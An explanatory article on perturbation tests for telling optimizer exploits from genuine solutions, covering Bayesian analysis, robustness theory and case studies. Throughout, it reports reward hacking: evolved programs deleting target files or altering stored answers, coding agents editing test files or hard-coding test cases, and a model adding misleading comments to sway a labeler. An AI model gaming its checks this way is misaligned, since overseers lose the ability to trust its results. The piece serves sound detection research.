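# Brittleness under perturbation as a test for optimizer exploits

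## What the perturbation test is and the terms it uses

Testing for brittleness under perturbation is a way to check results that look too good. When a search or learning algorithm returns a design with a surprisingly high score, a researcher changes a detail of the evaluation that shouldn't matter, runs the same design again and compares the two scores. Suppose the design is a simulated creature made of soft blocks that crosses a virtual floor at record speed. Simulators compute motion in small steps of time, called timesteps. The researcher halves the timestep, which should only make the physics a little more accurate, but the creature now barely moves because its speed came from errors caused by the larger timestep.

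That rerun is hypothetical, but researchers have seen the exploit behind it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues) describes a simulator that used a longer timestep for robots with fewer cells. Artificial selection for speed produced very small robots. Their lowest cells sank into the floor between timesteps, and the physics engine pushed them back out, which moved the robots along.

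Practitioners draw a rule of thumb from cases like this, that exploits collapse under perturbation while genuine solutions degrade gracefully. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) give a blunt version in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, writing that if an agent's high reward disappears when the physics parameters change slightly, the agent was exploiting a simulation bug. They reason that a legitimate improvement should withstand any change that affects only exploitable features and leaves the substance of the task alone.

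A test like this is needed because a surprising result is not necessarily an exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to search for new quantum-optics experiments in 2014. He believed that the equipment he allowed it could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement. A week later, the program had returned a design with ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know, though a bug would have been a reasonable guess.

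### Optimizers and evaluators

An optimizer is any procedure that proposes candidate solutions, obtains a score for each, and uses the scores to choose what to propose next. Evolutionary algorithms copy and mutate the highest scorers. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward it collects. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers built to look for new mathematics, a language model writes and rewrites short programs and an automated checker scores them. Because these procedures are guided only by the score, optimization "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole", as Dharna and colleagues put it.

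The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score, and it has three layers. The task instance is the specific problem, such as one maze or one list of numbers to sort. The simulator or environment is the world in which the candidate acts, which may be a physics engine, a video game, a sealed-off workspace on a server or a real electronic chip. The scoring code reads what happened and returns a number. When the candidate is a program, or an AI agent that writes programs, the test harness is the code that runs the submission, checks the result and reports pass or fail.

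The flaw can be in any layer. The soft robots exploited a flaw in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment where the flaw was in the task instance. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn from experience which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by alternating between eating and not eating. The flaw was in the scoring code in an experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs buggy software by evolving patches. The code scored each program by how closely its output matched target files on disk. One evolved program deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave full marks to it and to other programs that were still broken.

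The boundaries between these layers are not always clear. Dharna and colleagues use two broader categories, flawed objectives and flawed environments, and acknowledge that some cases fit either. In one, reinforcement-learning agents fighting small battles in the game StarCraft II ran out of the zone in which the simulator gave them control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently on their behalf. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary logic, so Dharna and colleagues classify it as an environment flaw. They say they would have classified the same behavior as a flawed objective if the fix had been to penalize the handover in the reward. The layers matter for the perturbation test because a rerun can only expose a flaw in something that the rerun changes.

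### Exploits and genuine solutions

An exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator, without doing what the evaluator is meant to measure. A well-known example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the in-game score, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, it averaged 20 percent more points than human players without needing to finish the course.

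A genuine solution is a candidate that does what the designers built the evaluator to measure, by whatever method. Akter and colleagues use *J* for the score that the evaluator gives and *H* for the true objective, such as completing the task or satisfying a human judge. An optimizer works on *J*. They define gaming as a systematic rise in the expected value of *J* without a corresponding rise in that of *H*. Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for nearly the same thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, applies that term to a policy that improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts. According to the survey, anyone who reports such a case should also state whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed, which is close to asking for a perturbation test.

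These definitions depend on what the designers wanted, which designers do not always know. Batra and colleagues removed a rule that ended a trial whenever a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low, and their algorithm produced a humanoid that immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. This is a genuine solution if the aim was forward motion, but an exploit if the aim was walking.

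The definitions also classify the candidate, not the conduct that produced it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, counts one run as a hack even though its submitted solution was correct and passed the original testing script. Under the definition above, that solution is genuine, though a supervisor might still want to know how the model behaved.

### What a perturbation changes

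A perturbation is a deliberate change to the evaluator that should leave the task the same. Each perturbation changes one aspect of the evaluator, called the perturbation axis. Researchers most often vary six axes.

The seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Evaluations often randomize part of a task, such as the layout of a level or the order of the questions, and a new seed produces a new version of the same task. It changes only what the evaluator draws at random. In the food-and-poison experiment the alternation was fixed, so new seeds would not have revealed that the networks relied on it unless the researchers first randomized the order.

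Changing the timestep checks for simulation artifacts, which are behaviors that come from a simulator's approximations and have no counterpart in the physics it models. For example, integration error let some virtual swimmers reach impossible speeds by twitching. Noise means small random errors in what the candidate senses or in the forces acting on it, such as joint-angle readings that are off by a fraction of a degree. Noise usually hurts a controller that depends on one exact sequence of contacts more than it hurts one that corrects itself as it goes.

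The starting state is where and how a trial begins. In early work on virtual creatures, Karl Sims scored them by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snakelike motion. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting. If such a creature had started the trial lying flat, it would have had no height to convert into speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. The fall obeyed the laws of physics, so a finer timestep would not have lowered the score.

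Renaming objects is a perturbation mainly for language models, which work from words. A puzzle about stacking blocks stays the same if the blocks become crates, or if nonsense words replace every noun. Comments in a computer program are similar, because they don't affect what the program does. Pourcel and colleagues had one language model write programming puzzles and another label the skills each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that listed skills its code never used, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The researchers responded by showing the second model the code without comments.

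Finally, the scoring environment is where the check runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training setup in which a model submits a software patch and the developers evaluate it in a separate environment, so changes the model made to its own workspace do not carry over into the verifier. GenProg's file-deleting program would have failed in this setup, because the separate environment would have had a fresh copy of the target files.

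### Collapse, graceful degradation and the four cases

A collapse is the loss of most of the score under a small perturbation. Graceful degradation is a fall in score roughly proportional to the size of the perturbation, so that *J*(0) − *J*(*d*) ≈ *k* × *d*, where *J*(0) is the original score, *J*(*d*) is the score under a perturbation of size *d*, and *k* is a modest constant. A walking robot degrades gracefully if it covers 2 percent less ground under 1 percent sensor noise and 4 percent less under 2 percent noise. It collapses if it loses nine tenths of its distance under 1 percent noise.

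These terms fit some axes better than others. A researcher can change timesteps, noise and starting positions by small or large amounts, but changes to seeds and names have no meaningful size, since seed 8 is no closer to seed 7 than seed 9,000 is. For seeds and names, a researcher can only rerun the candidate many times with different values and check whether the original score was typical.

A collapse directly reveals a dependency, meaning a feature of the evaluator that the candidate's score depends on. It does not directly show whether the dependency is also a flaw, which is why the rule of thumb leaves out two of the four possible cases.

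| | Score collapses | Score survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit** | The food-and-poison networks, once the order is random | A "repaired" sorting program that returns an empty list, on any input (a miss) |
| **Genuine solution** | An evolved tone detector, after a move to another part of its chip (a false alarm) | FunSearch's cap sets, on any recheck |

The rule describes the top-left and bottom-right cells. A network that ignores the objects in front of it can do no better than chance when food and poison arrive at random. A cap set is a collection of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on one line, and FunSearch produced larger ones than mathematicians had known. Anyone can check such a set by going through its points, and the answer does not vary with the seed or the machine. (The same system also turned out exploits. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, recalls evolved programs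 that located the stored correct answer in memory and altered it.)

A miss is an exploit that the perturbation test fails to detect. When MIT Lincoln Lab tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This version keeps its perfect score on new numbers, longer lists and new seeds, and only a stricter scoring rule would lower the score. Such misses are not rare with language models. Akter and colleagues assembled 450 examples of exploits that do not depend on formatting, and report that their perturbations alone caught between 11 and 18 percent, depending on the type.

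A false alarm is a genuine solution that the test marks as an exploit. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, without a clock or any outside components. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did this without visible error. It detected tones on a physical chip, so there was no simulator to exploit. But its performance dropped when Thompson held certain cells at a constant value, even though no wire led from those cells to the output. He suspected that these cells affected the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, moving the circuit elsewhere on the same chip could degrade it enough to require further evolution.

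The value of a rerun as evidence depends on how common these two cases are. A collapse is poor evidence of an exploit if many genuine solutions are as brittle as Thompson's circuit, and survival is poor evidence of a genuine solution if many exploits are as robust as the empty list. The same candidate can also survive changes on one axis and collapse on another. Thompson tested his circuits on ten tones, reshuffled for each evaluation, and the final circuit handled every order. A researcher who varied only the order would have accepted the circuit, but one who varied only its position on the chip might have rejected it.

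## The argument for the test and the conditions it needs

By definition, an exploit depends on a flaw in the evaluator, so a perturbation that removes the flaw also removes the score. A genuine solution depends on the task, which the perturbation preserves, so it should keep most of its score.

The argument's claim about exploits is close to true by definition, but its claim about genuine solutions can fail because a candidate that depends on the task may depend on other things too. Let *D* be the set of a candidate's dependencies, *T* the set of evaluator features that make up the task, and *P* the set of features that a perturbation changes. By definition, *P* and *T* do not overlap. But the score falls when *P* overlaps with *D*, and *D* can include features outside *T*. Thompson's tone detector did its task, but it also depended on its position on the chip, which is irrelevant to telling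 tones apart.

### The two conditions

A collapse is therefore good evidence of an exploit only under two conditions. If the candidate is an exploit, the perturbation axis must affect something it depends on, so that *P* and *D* overlap. If the candidate is genuine, the axis must not affect anything it depends on, so that *P* and *D* don't overlap.

A perturbation can expose an exploit by disrupting something else the exploit depends on, which is easier than removing the flaw itself. A virtual swimmer that gains speed by twitching depends on integration error, but probably also on the rhythm of its twitches. Sensor noise doesn't remove the integration error, but it may disrupt the rhythm and lower the score. Exploits that depend only on the flaw are much harder to catch. For example, the sorting program that returns an empty list depends only on a missing check in the scoring code.

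Researchers tend to vary whatever is easiest to vary, often the seed or the test inputs, but an attack on the test harness may not depend on either. In *EvilGenie*, coding agents could hard-code the test cases or edit the testing files, and test cases they had never seen improved detection only minimally.

Varying more axes makes the test more likely to expose a flaw, since the researcher doesn't know in advance where one might be, but it also makes the test more likely to disrupt something a genuine solution depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine solution has a 20 percent chance of collapsing on any one axis, independently of the others. Over six axes, the chance of at least one collapse is 1 − 0.8⁶, so a researcher who treated any collapse as proof of an exploit would reject about 74 percent of genuine solutions. Researchers can reduce this risk by varying the same features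 during the search, so that a candidate that depends on them is unlikely to win. This is the idea behind Nick Jakobi's theory of simulation noise for evolved robot controllers.

### The test as a likelihood ratio

Because neither condition holds perfectly, a rerun provides evidence and not a verdict. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of that evidence. Written in odds, it is:

odds of an exploit after a collapse = odds before × P(collapse | exploit) / P(collapse | genuine)

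The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A collapse makes an exploit more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. For a pass, the researcher uses the same formula with the two survival rates in place of the collapse rates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of surprising results like this one are exploits, that exploits collapse 80 percent of the time under the chosen perturbation, and that genuine solutions collapse 20 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a collapse is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Prior odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, so a collapse raises the probability of an exploit from 0.30 to about 0.63. That justifies investigating, but more than a third of collapses would be false alarms. If the result survives the perturbation, the probability falls to about 0.10.

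Now suppose that the exploit is in the scoring code and the researcher varies only the seed. The exploit hardly depends on the seed, so it collapses only 5 percent of the time, while genuine solutions still collapse 20 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a collapse is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. A collapse therefore *lowers* the probability of an exploit to about 0.10, because genuine solutions are the more brittle group. A pass raises it slightly, to about 0.34, although most people would find a pass reassuring.

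The table adds two more cases, with the same prior of 0.30.

| Invented case | Collapse rate, exploits | Collapse rate, genuine | Exploit probability after a collapse | Exploit probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The axis touches the exploit's dependency | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| The exploit is in the scoring code and only seeds vary | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half of exploits are of each of these kinds | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
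| The axis touches the exploit, but genuine solutions are brittle too | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The third row is probably the most realistic, because a researcher with a surprising result rarely knows which layer to suspect. In the last row, perturbing along the axis also breaks genuine solutions, so a collapse moves the probability by only three points, even though the exploit collapses as reliably as before.

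Repeating the test on one axis adds less evidence than it seems to. If a candidate survives 20 new seeds, the researcher can't multiply 20 likelihood ratios as if the reruns were independent, because an exploit that doesn't depend on the seed survives all 20 for the same reason it survived the first.

To apply the formula to a real case, a researcher needs actual collapse rates for exploits and for genuine solutions. The figures that Akter and colleagues report for their detection method in reinforcement learning can't supply these rates. They give a precision of 78.4 percent (the share of flagged cases that were exploits) and a recall of 81.7 percent (the share of exploits that were flagged). An earlier version of the same paper, Shihab, Akter and Sharma's *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), gave the same two figures for a set of six detectors,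 none of which reruns a candidate under changed conditions. One detector flags statistically extreme scores, another flags unusual sequences of actions, and two compare the training reward with a separately measured true objective.

Even a valid precision figure would not transfer directly to another setting, because precision depends on how common exploits are in the test set. A precision of 78.4 percent means odds of about 3.6 to 1 that a flagged case is an exploit. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 if half the test cases are exploits, but about 8.5 if only 30 percent are.

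### Why genuine solutions can be fragile: highly optimized tolerance

The collapse rate for genuine solutions would be low if good solutions were generally sturdy, but there are theoretical reasons to think that optimization often makes them less so. One of the best-known arguments comes from *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, in which the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle set out to explain why engineered and evolved systems cope so well with some disturbances and so badly with others.

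Their example is a forest on a square grid, with 32 cells on each side in their numerical runs. Each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands in one cell. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The yield is *Y* = *ρ* − ⟨*f*⟩, where *ρ* is the share of cells with trees and ⟨*f*⟩ is the average share that burns. The designer knows how likely a spark is in each cell, and arranges the trees to maximize *Y*. One of Carlson and Doyle's procedures, a simple optimizer, starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time wherever it gives the highest expected yield. It reached yields above 0.9, at densities where fire would destroy much of a randomly planted forest.

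The resulting forests consist of compact blocks of trees with firebreaks between them. The blocks are small where sparks are likely and large where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model, which shows how strong this pattern is. For a forest of area 1 in two dimensions, the mean yield is:

*Y* = 1 − ∫ *p*(*r*) *s*(*r*) d*r* − 2*ag* ∫ *s*(*r*)^(−1/2) d*r*

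Here *p*(*r*) is the probability density of a spark at location *r*, *s*(*r*) is the area of the block around that location, *a* is the land lost per unit length of firebreak, and *g* is a constant that depends on the blocks' shape. The first integral is the expected fire damage and the second is the land lost to firebreaks. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives *s* = (*ag*/*p*)^(2/3). So where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best block is 100 times larger.

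That is the right choice while sparks follow the expected distribution. If they start to land where they used to be rare, each one burns a huge block. Carlson and Doyle found that a forest optimized for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of sparks does badly when sparks land uniformly, with large fires becoming more likely than small ones. The forest is also very sensitive to design flaws, because one misplaced tree in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next block. Neither problem affects randomly planted forests much, though their yields are far lower.

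The optimized forest is a genuine solution. It produces more timber by limiting fires, as its designer intended, without exploiting any error in the evaluator. Yet it would fail a perturbation test that moved the sparks. Carlson and Doyle write that when small rearrangements or changes in boundary conditions radically alter a system's behavior, the system is probably highly optimized. This is nearly the opposite of what practitioners infer from a collapse. They also say that it is hard to predict which details such a system is sensitive to, so a researcher can't easily pick an axis that spares genuine solutions.

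One could object that moving the sparks changes the task. If the task is to grow timber under one region's known pattern of lightning, then a new pattern is a new task, and the collapse isn't a false alarm because the rerun was never a valid perturbation. If the task is to grow timber despite fires, the collapse does count. The misplaced tree is a clearer case because it is an error in building the design, not a change in its purpose.

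Much of the published criticism of highly optimized tolerance concerns Carlson and Doyle's separate claim that optimization explains why the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow power laws, in which large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they had to assume other power laws to derive this one. Newman and colleagues calculated a slope of −3/2 for the cumulative distribution of fire sizes in two dimensions, whereas Carlson and Doyle's simulations gave about −1 and real forest fires about −1/2. These are good reasons to doubt the model as an account of forest fires, which Carlson and Doyle never intended it to be, but they don't affect the argument that a design fitted to one set of disturbances is exposed to others.

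Biologists have applied the same idea to living systems, though mostly through models. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, analyzed three models of how cells control their division and found that the fragile mechanisms were targets of drugs in cancer trials. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models an aging immune system, which replaces general-purpose cells with cells tuned to past infections. The modeled system gets better at handling common infections but worse at handling rare ones because it overspecializes, not because defects build up. The perturbation test could not distinguish these two causes, because a rerun would show the same loss of performance in either case.

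### The price of robustness

A designer can make a solution sturdier if she is willing to give up some of its score. Robust optimization is the branch of mathematics that deals with this trade. Let *J*(*x*, *u*) be the score of candidate *x* under conditions *u*, let *u*₀ be the conditions in the original evaluator, and let *U* be the range of conditions that the designer wants the solution to survive. Ordinary optimization looks for the candidate *x*\* with the highest *J*(*x*, *u*₀). Robust optimization looks for the candidate *x*ᴿ whose worst score anywhere in *U* is highest. The price of robustness is the difference between them under the original conditions:

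price = *J*(*x*\*, *u*₀) − *J*(*x*ᴿ, *u*₀)

A robust solution never does better than *x*\* under *u*₀, because no candidate does. Suppose that a courier can take a bridge, which takes 30 minutes when it's open and 90 when it's closed, or a road that always takes 33. The road is the robust choice, and it takes 3 minutes longer than the open bridge. A search that only simulates days when the bridge is open will always choose the bridge, because it's the faster route on those days. The bridge route takes three times as long when the bridge is closed, even though it isn't an exploit in any ordinary sense.

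The loss in objective value grows with the size of *U*. Planning for everything to go wrong at once usually makes this loss very large, so a common method sets a budget, often written Γ, for how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values together. A budget of zero gives the ordinary optimum, and a larger budget gives more protection but a greater loss.

Newman and colleagues offer evidence that the risk of large losses can be reduced with little loss in average yield. They replaced Carlson and Doyle's goal of maximizing average yield with a risk-averse one, in which the value of an outcome with loss *s* is (1 − *s*)^α/α. Setting α = 1 gives the original goal, and lower values penalize large losses more heavily. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the mean yield was 0.904 for the original goal, 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5, while the risk of very large fires fell sharply. They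 conjectured that the risk-averse forests would also cope better with faulty firebreaks and changes in the distribution of sparks, because their largest blocks are smaller, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledged that the loss in average yield could be much larger in other models.

These results often favor the perturbation test, because if robustness sacrifices little yield, a genuine solution will often have a sturdy version that scores almost as well. But an optimizer may still choose the fragile version, since a gap of 0.004 in yield is enough to decide a search that compares candidates on mean yield alone. Newman and colleagues suggest that blind evolutionary processes might optimize yield this way, with no aversion to risk, and many artificial optimizers do the same.

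### Unstable systems

In some tasks, such as balancing a pole on its end, errors grow unless something corrects them. If the pole leans slightly and is left alone, the lean grows roughly as *ε*e^(*λt*), where *ε* is the initial perturbation, *t* is time and *λ* is a growth rate set by the physics. The lean reaches a limit Δ after a time of (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*ε*). Because of the logarithm, making the perturbation ten times smaller adds only 2.3/*λ* to this time, which is less than half a second when the growth rate is 5 per second.

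The size of the fall in score does not always depend on the size of the perturbation. A controller that replays a fixed sequence of pushes may balance a pole perfectly in a simulator without noise, yet drop it under almost any noise, however small. The simulator may have no flaw, and the controller does keep the pole up there, but designers who wanted a controller that could balance a pole in general might reasonably say it exploits the absence of noise.

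Feedback controllers, which measure the system's state and correct it as they go, handle such errors much better, but an optimal one can still be extremely fragile. Control engineers knew that the linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator, which minimizes a quadratic cost when it can measure a linear system's full state, has guaranteed safety margins. John Doyle cites these as 60 degrees of phase and 6 decibels of gain. Phase error is roughly a delay in the control signal, and gain is the signal's strength. A 6-decibel margin means the system stays stable even if the gain falls by half.

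Real controllers usually have to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The optimal controller for that case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, and engineers wanted to know whether it came with any guaranteed margins. The entire abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." His proof is a counterexample, an unstable system with two state variables. Let *q* be the weight that the cost function puts on errors in the state, and *w* the strength of the random disturbances relative to the measurement noise. Let *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *h* = 2 + √(4 + *w*). If the true gain is *m* times the gain that the designer assumed, the system can be stable only when:

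1 − (*f* + *h* − 4)/(2*fh*) < *m* < 1 + 1/(*fh*)

With *q* and *w* both equal to 1, this range runs from about 0.875 to 1.056, so a gain 6 percent too high makes the system unstable. As *q* and *w* grow, so do *f* and *h*, and the range's width shrinks towards zero. The controller is still optimal for the problem as its designer stated it.

Doyle showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed robustness, but he did not show that all of them are fragile. A later paper, *Allowable parameter variations and robustness recovery in LQG regulators*, finds that the variations an LQG regulator is guaranteed to tolerate are often small, but under some conditions can be as large as those of the LQ regulator. It also describes a way to recover lost robustness through the design. So when an optimized controller collapses, a researcher can't assume either that an exploit is the cause or that the collapse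 was an inevitable result of optimization.

### Luck as a rival explanation

A score can also fall on a rerun because the first score overstated the candidate's quality. When an evaluation involves randomness, each score is the candidate's true quality plus some error. A search that reports its highest scorer tends to pick a candidate whose error was favorable. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

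A simple example of the optimizer's curse, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will on average get 0.85 less than estimated. The gap widens with the number of options, to about 2.5 for the best of 100 and about 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Modern searches can easily score thousands of candidates.

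The effect is smaller when the options differ in quality, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its quality. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their original figures for this case in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding an error in their simulation model, but the pattern held. Luck is therefore likely to matter most when a search has many candidates of nearly equal quality.

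Statisticians correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a retrospective blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler and a paper published a year later both did so with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the options truly vary and uses that to discount each individual score. In the simplest version, true quality and noise both follow bell curves, and the expected true quality of a candidate with score *V* is:

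average + *A*/(*A* + *B*) × (*V* − average)

Here *A* is the variance of true quality among the candidates and *B* is the variance of the noise. Suppose that candidates average 100 points, their true quality has a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Then *A* = 25, *B* = 100 and the multiplier is 0.2. A candidate that scored 140 would score about 108 on average on a fresh run, even with no exploit or perturbation.

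The fall from 140 to 108 is only 23 percent of the score, which is not a collapse as defined earlier. But it is 80 percent of the candidate's lead over the average, and the lead is often what made the result surprising. A researcher who compares leads will see what looks just like the collapse of an exploit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she puts the chance of an exploit at 30 percent, a genuine solution at 40 percent and luck at 30 percent, and that the lead would vanish in 80, 20 and 90 percent of these cases respectively. If it does vanish, the probabilities become 41 percent for an exploit, 14 percent for a genuine solution and 46 percent for luck. If she had left out luck, she would have put the exploit at 75 percent.

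A control run can separate luck from exploits. The researcher repeats the original evaluation with fresh noise, changing nothing else, enough times to average out the noise. A lucky candidate's score falls towards its true quality, while a candidate that exploits a coarse timestep keeps its score until the timestep changes. The control doesn't work if the evaluator is deterministic or always uses the same seed, because every repeat returns the same score. The researcher then has to change the seed, and a lower score could mean either that the candidate was lucky on the original seed or that it relied on something specific to that seed, such as a fixed layout.

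Another approach is to raise the bar for success according to the number of candidates tried, which researchers in finance call deflation. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) studies what happens when this correction is part of the evaluator in an automated search for strategies, so that the search can learn to optimize against it as it would against any other part. To guard against this, the researchers fixed hardened versions of the bar before the experiment. They then measured how readily the search learned to exploit the correction and how well their defenses prevented it.

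## Case reports of finds that vanished when conditions changed

Practitioners most often cite stories about individual designs as evidence for the rule of thumb. Most of these stories come from researchers who evolve robots and virtual creatures in simulators. In the best-known story, a few lines of algebra show why a finer timestep should destroy the exploit.

### Swimming creatures and the timestep

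Lehman and colleagues report that when Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures, his simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up when something moved quickly. Some creatures gained free energy from these errors by twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

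A twitching body part behaves roughly like a weight on a spring. Let *x* be its displacement, *v* its velocity and *ω* its frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −*ω*²*x*. With a timestep of *h*, Euler's method computes:

new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *hω*²*x*

The energy per unit of mass is *E* = ½(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²). Putting the new values into this formula makes the terms in *xv* cancel, which leaves:

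new *E* = (1 + *ω*²*h*²) × *E*

A real weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same energy, but the simulated one gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its cycle. One simulated second contains 1/*h* steps, so the energy grows by a factor of (1 + *ω*²*h*²)^(1/*h*), or roughly e^(*ω*²*h*), each second. The table gives the energy after one simulated second as a multiple of the starting energy.

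| Timestep | Slow motion (*ω* = 2) | Fast motion (*ω* = 20) | Fast motion with drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.04 | 50 | 2.7 |
| 0.005 s | 1.02 | 7.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 s | 1.004 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Exact motion | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The slow column shows why a researcher could use Euler's method for a long time without noticing a problem. But at 20 radians per second, only about three cycles a second, the same timestep multiplies the energy fifty-fold.

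Water also takes energy out of a moving body through drag. If drag removes energy at a rate of *γ* per second, each step multiplies the energy by about 1 − *γh* + *ω*²*h*², so the body part gains energy only if the timestep is longer than *γ*/*ω*². The last column uses *γ* = 3, which puts the threshold at 0.0075 seconds. When the timestep is cut from 0.01 to 0.005 seconds, a motion that nearly tripled its energy each second instead loses almost two thirds of it each second. A creature that relied on this energy would lose its propulsion.

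Euler's method also gives the wrong speed for a creature that really paddles, but the error shrinks in proportion to the timestep. If the true distance is 2 meters, the creature might swim 2.2 meters at a timestep of 0.01 seconds, 2.1 meters at 0.005 and 2.02 meters at 0.001.

The direction of the error depends on the integration method. Implicit Euler, which uses the acceleration at the end of each step, divides the energy by 1 + *ω*²*h*², while explicit Euler multiplies it by that factor. In a simulator that uses implicit Euler, a finer timestep would raise the score of a genuine swimmer that relies on quick strokes.

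Sims coauthored the collection, so the story is close to first-hand. Lehman and colleagues say that after Sims patched the simulator, evolution eventually produced other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. That is evidence about a new search under better physics. They don't say that anyone reran a twitching creature with a finer timestep, so the claim that the old creature would have collapsed is based on the algebra.

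### Other flaws in simulated physics

The same gap appears in other anecdotes. When tiny soft robots vibrated across the floor, the researchers increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the timestep calculation, all at once. It is unclear which change would have stopped a given robot, and the size limit excluded the small ones outright.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If two of a creature's body parts touched at the corners in a certain way, the collision code threw the creature into the air. A finer timestep might not have removed the bug, since it was in the collision code. Small random errors in the joint angles probably would have made the jump unreliable, because the corners had to touch in that particular way.

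Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes show that an exploit can look robust when the most obvious condition is varied. In 1997 he was evolving software to control the cable that stops a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Almost immediately, the search found controllers that seemed to brake nearly perfectly, even for heavy bombers. Feldt had expected the problem to be hard and found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were creating forces too large for it to store, which rolled over to zero. If the simulator had stored force as a whole number up to 65,535, for example, a force of 66,000 would have registered as 464. The simulator then reported almost no stress on the plane or its pilot.

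Changing the aircraft's weight would have been a natural perturbation, but the scores for bombers suggest that the controllers would have passed that test. Storing the force in a larger number format would have exposed the exploit immediately.

Fixing one flaw in an evaluator can leave others that an optimizer can exploit. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search exploited a different gap and returned another impossible arrangement, after which the physicists ended the collaboration.

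### Checkerboards in structural design

Engineers ran into the same problem in topology optimization, in which software decides where to put material in a part to make it as stiff as possible for its weight. The software divides the part into small elements, typically squares with a node at each corner, and computes how the nodes move under load. Optimizers often returned designs with regions where solid and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard.

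These regions look stiff only because of how the elements work. Suppose the software stretches a checkerboard sheet evenly. Each solid square pulls on its four corner nodes. Every node inside the sheet joins two diagonally opposite solid squares, whose pulls cancel exactly. The nodes therefore stay where the even stretch put them, and the sheet seems half as stiff as a solid one in every direction. Half is the upper limit for any layout that uses half the material. Parallel bars reach it along their length, but no real layout reaches it in all directions at once.

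In a real sheet, the solid squares would touch only at their corners, where the load would concentrate and the squares would pull apart or pivot. A four-node square can't represent this, because it can deform in only a few simple ways.

An engineer can expose the exploit by keeping the layout and dividing each square into many smaller elements. The simulation can then represent the bending near the corners, and the stiffness falls towards almost nothing as the mesh gets finer. Rerunning the optimizer on a finer mesh of the same type of element doesn't help, because it tends to return a finer checkerboard that looks just as stiff. Retesting the original layout can therefore reveal an exploit that rerunning the optimizer misses, which is one reason to be careful with anecdotes that report only a rerun.

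The choice of replacement element matters too. Elements with an extra rotation at each corner give the checkerboard the same false stiffness as standard ones. Eight-node elements reduce this false stiffness if they use a modified method of summing the stiffness inside each element. An engineer who tested the design only with the first kind would conclude that it had survived a change of element.

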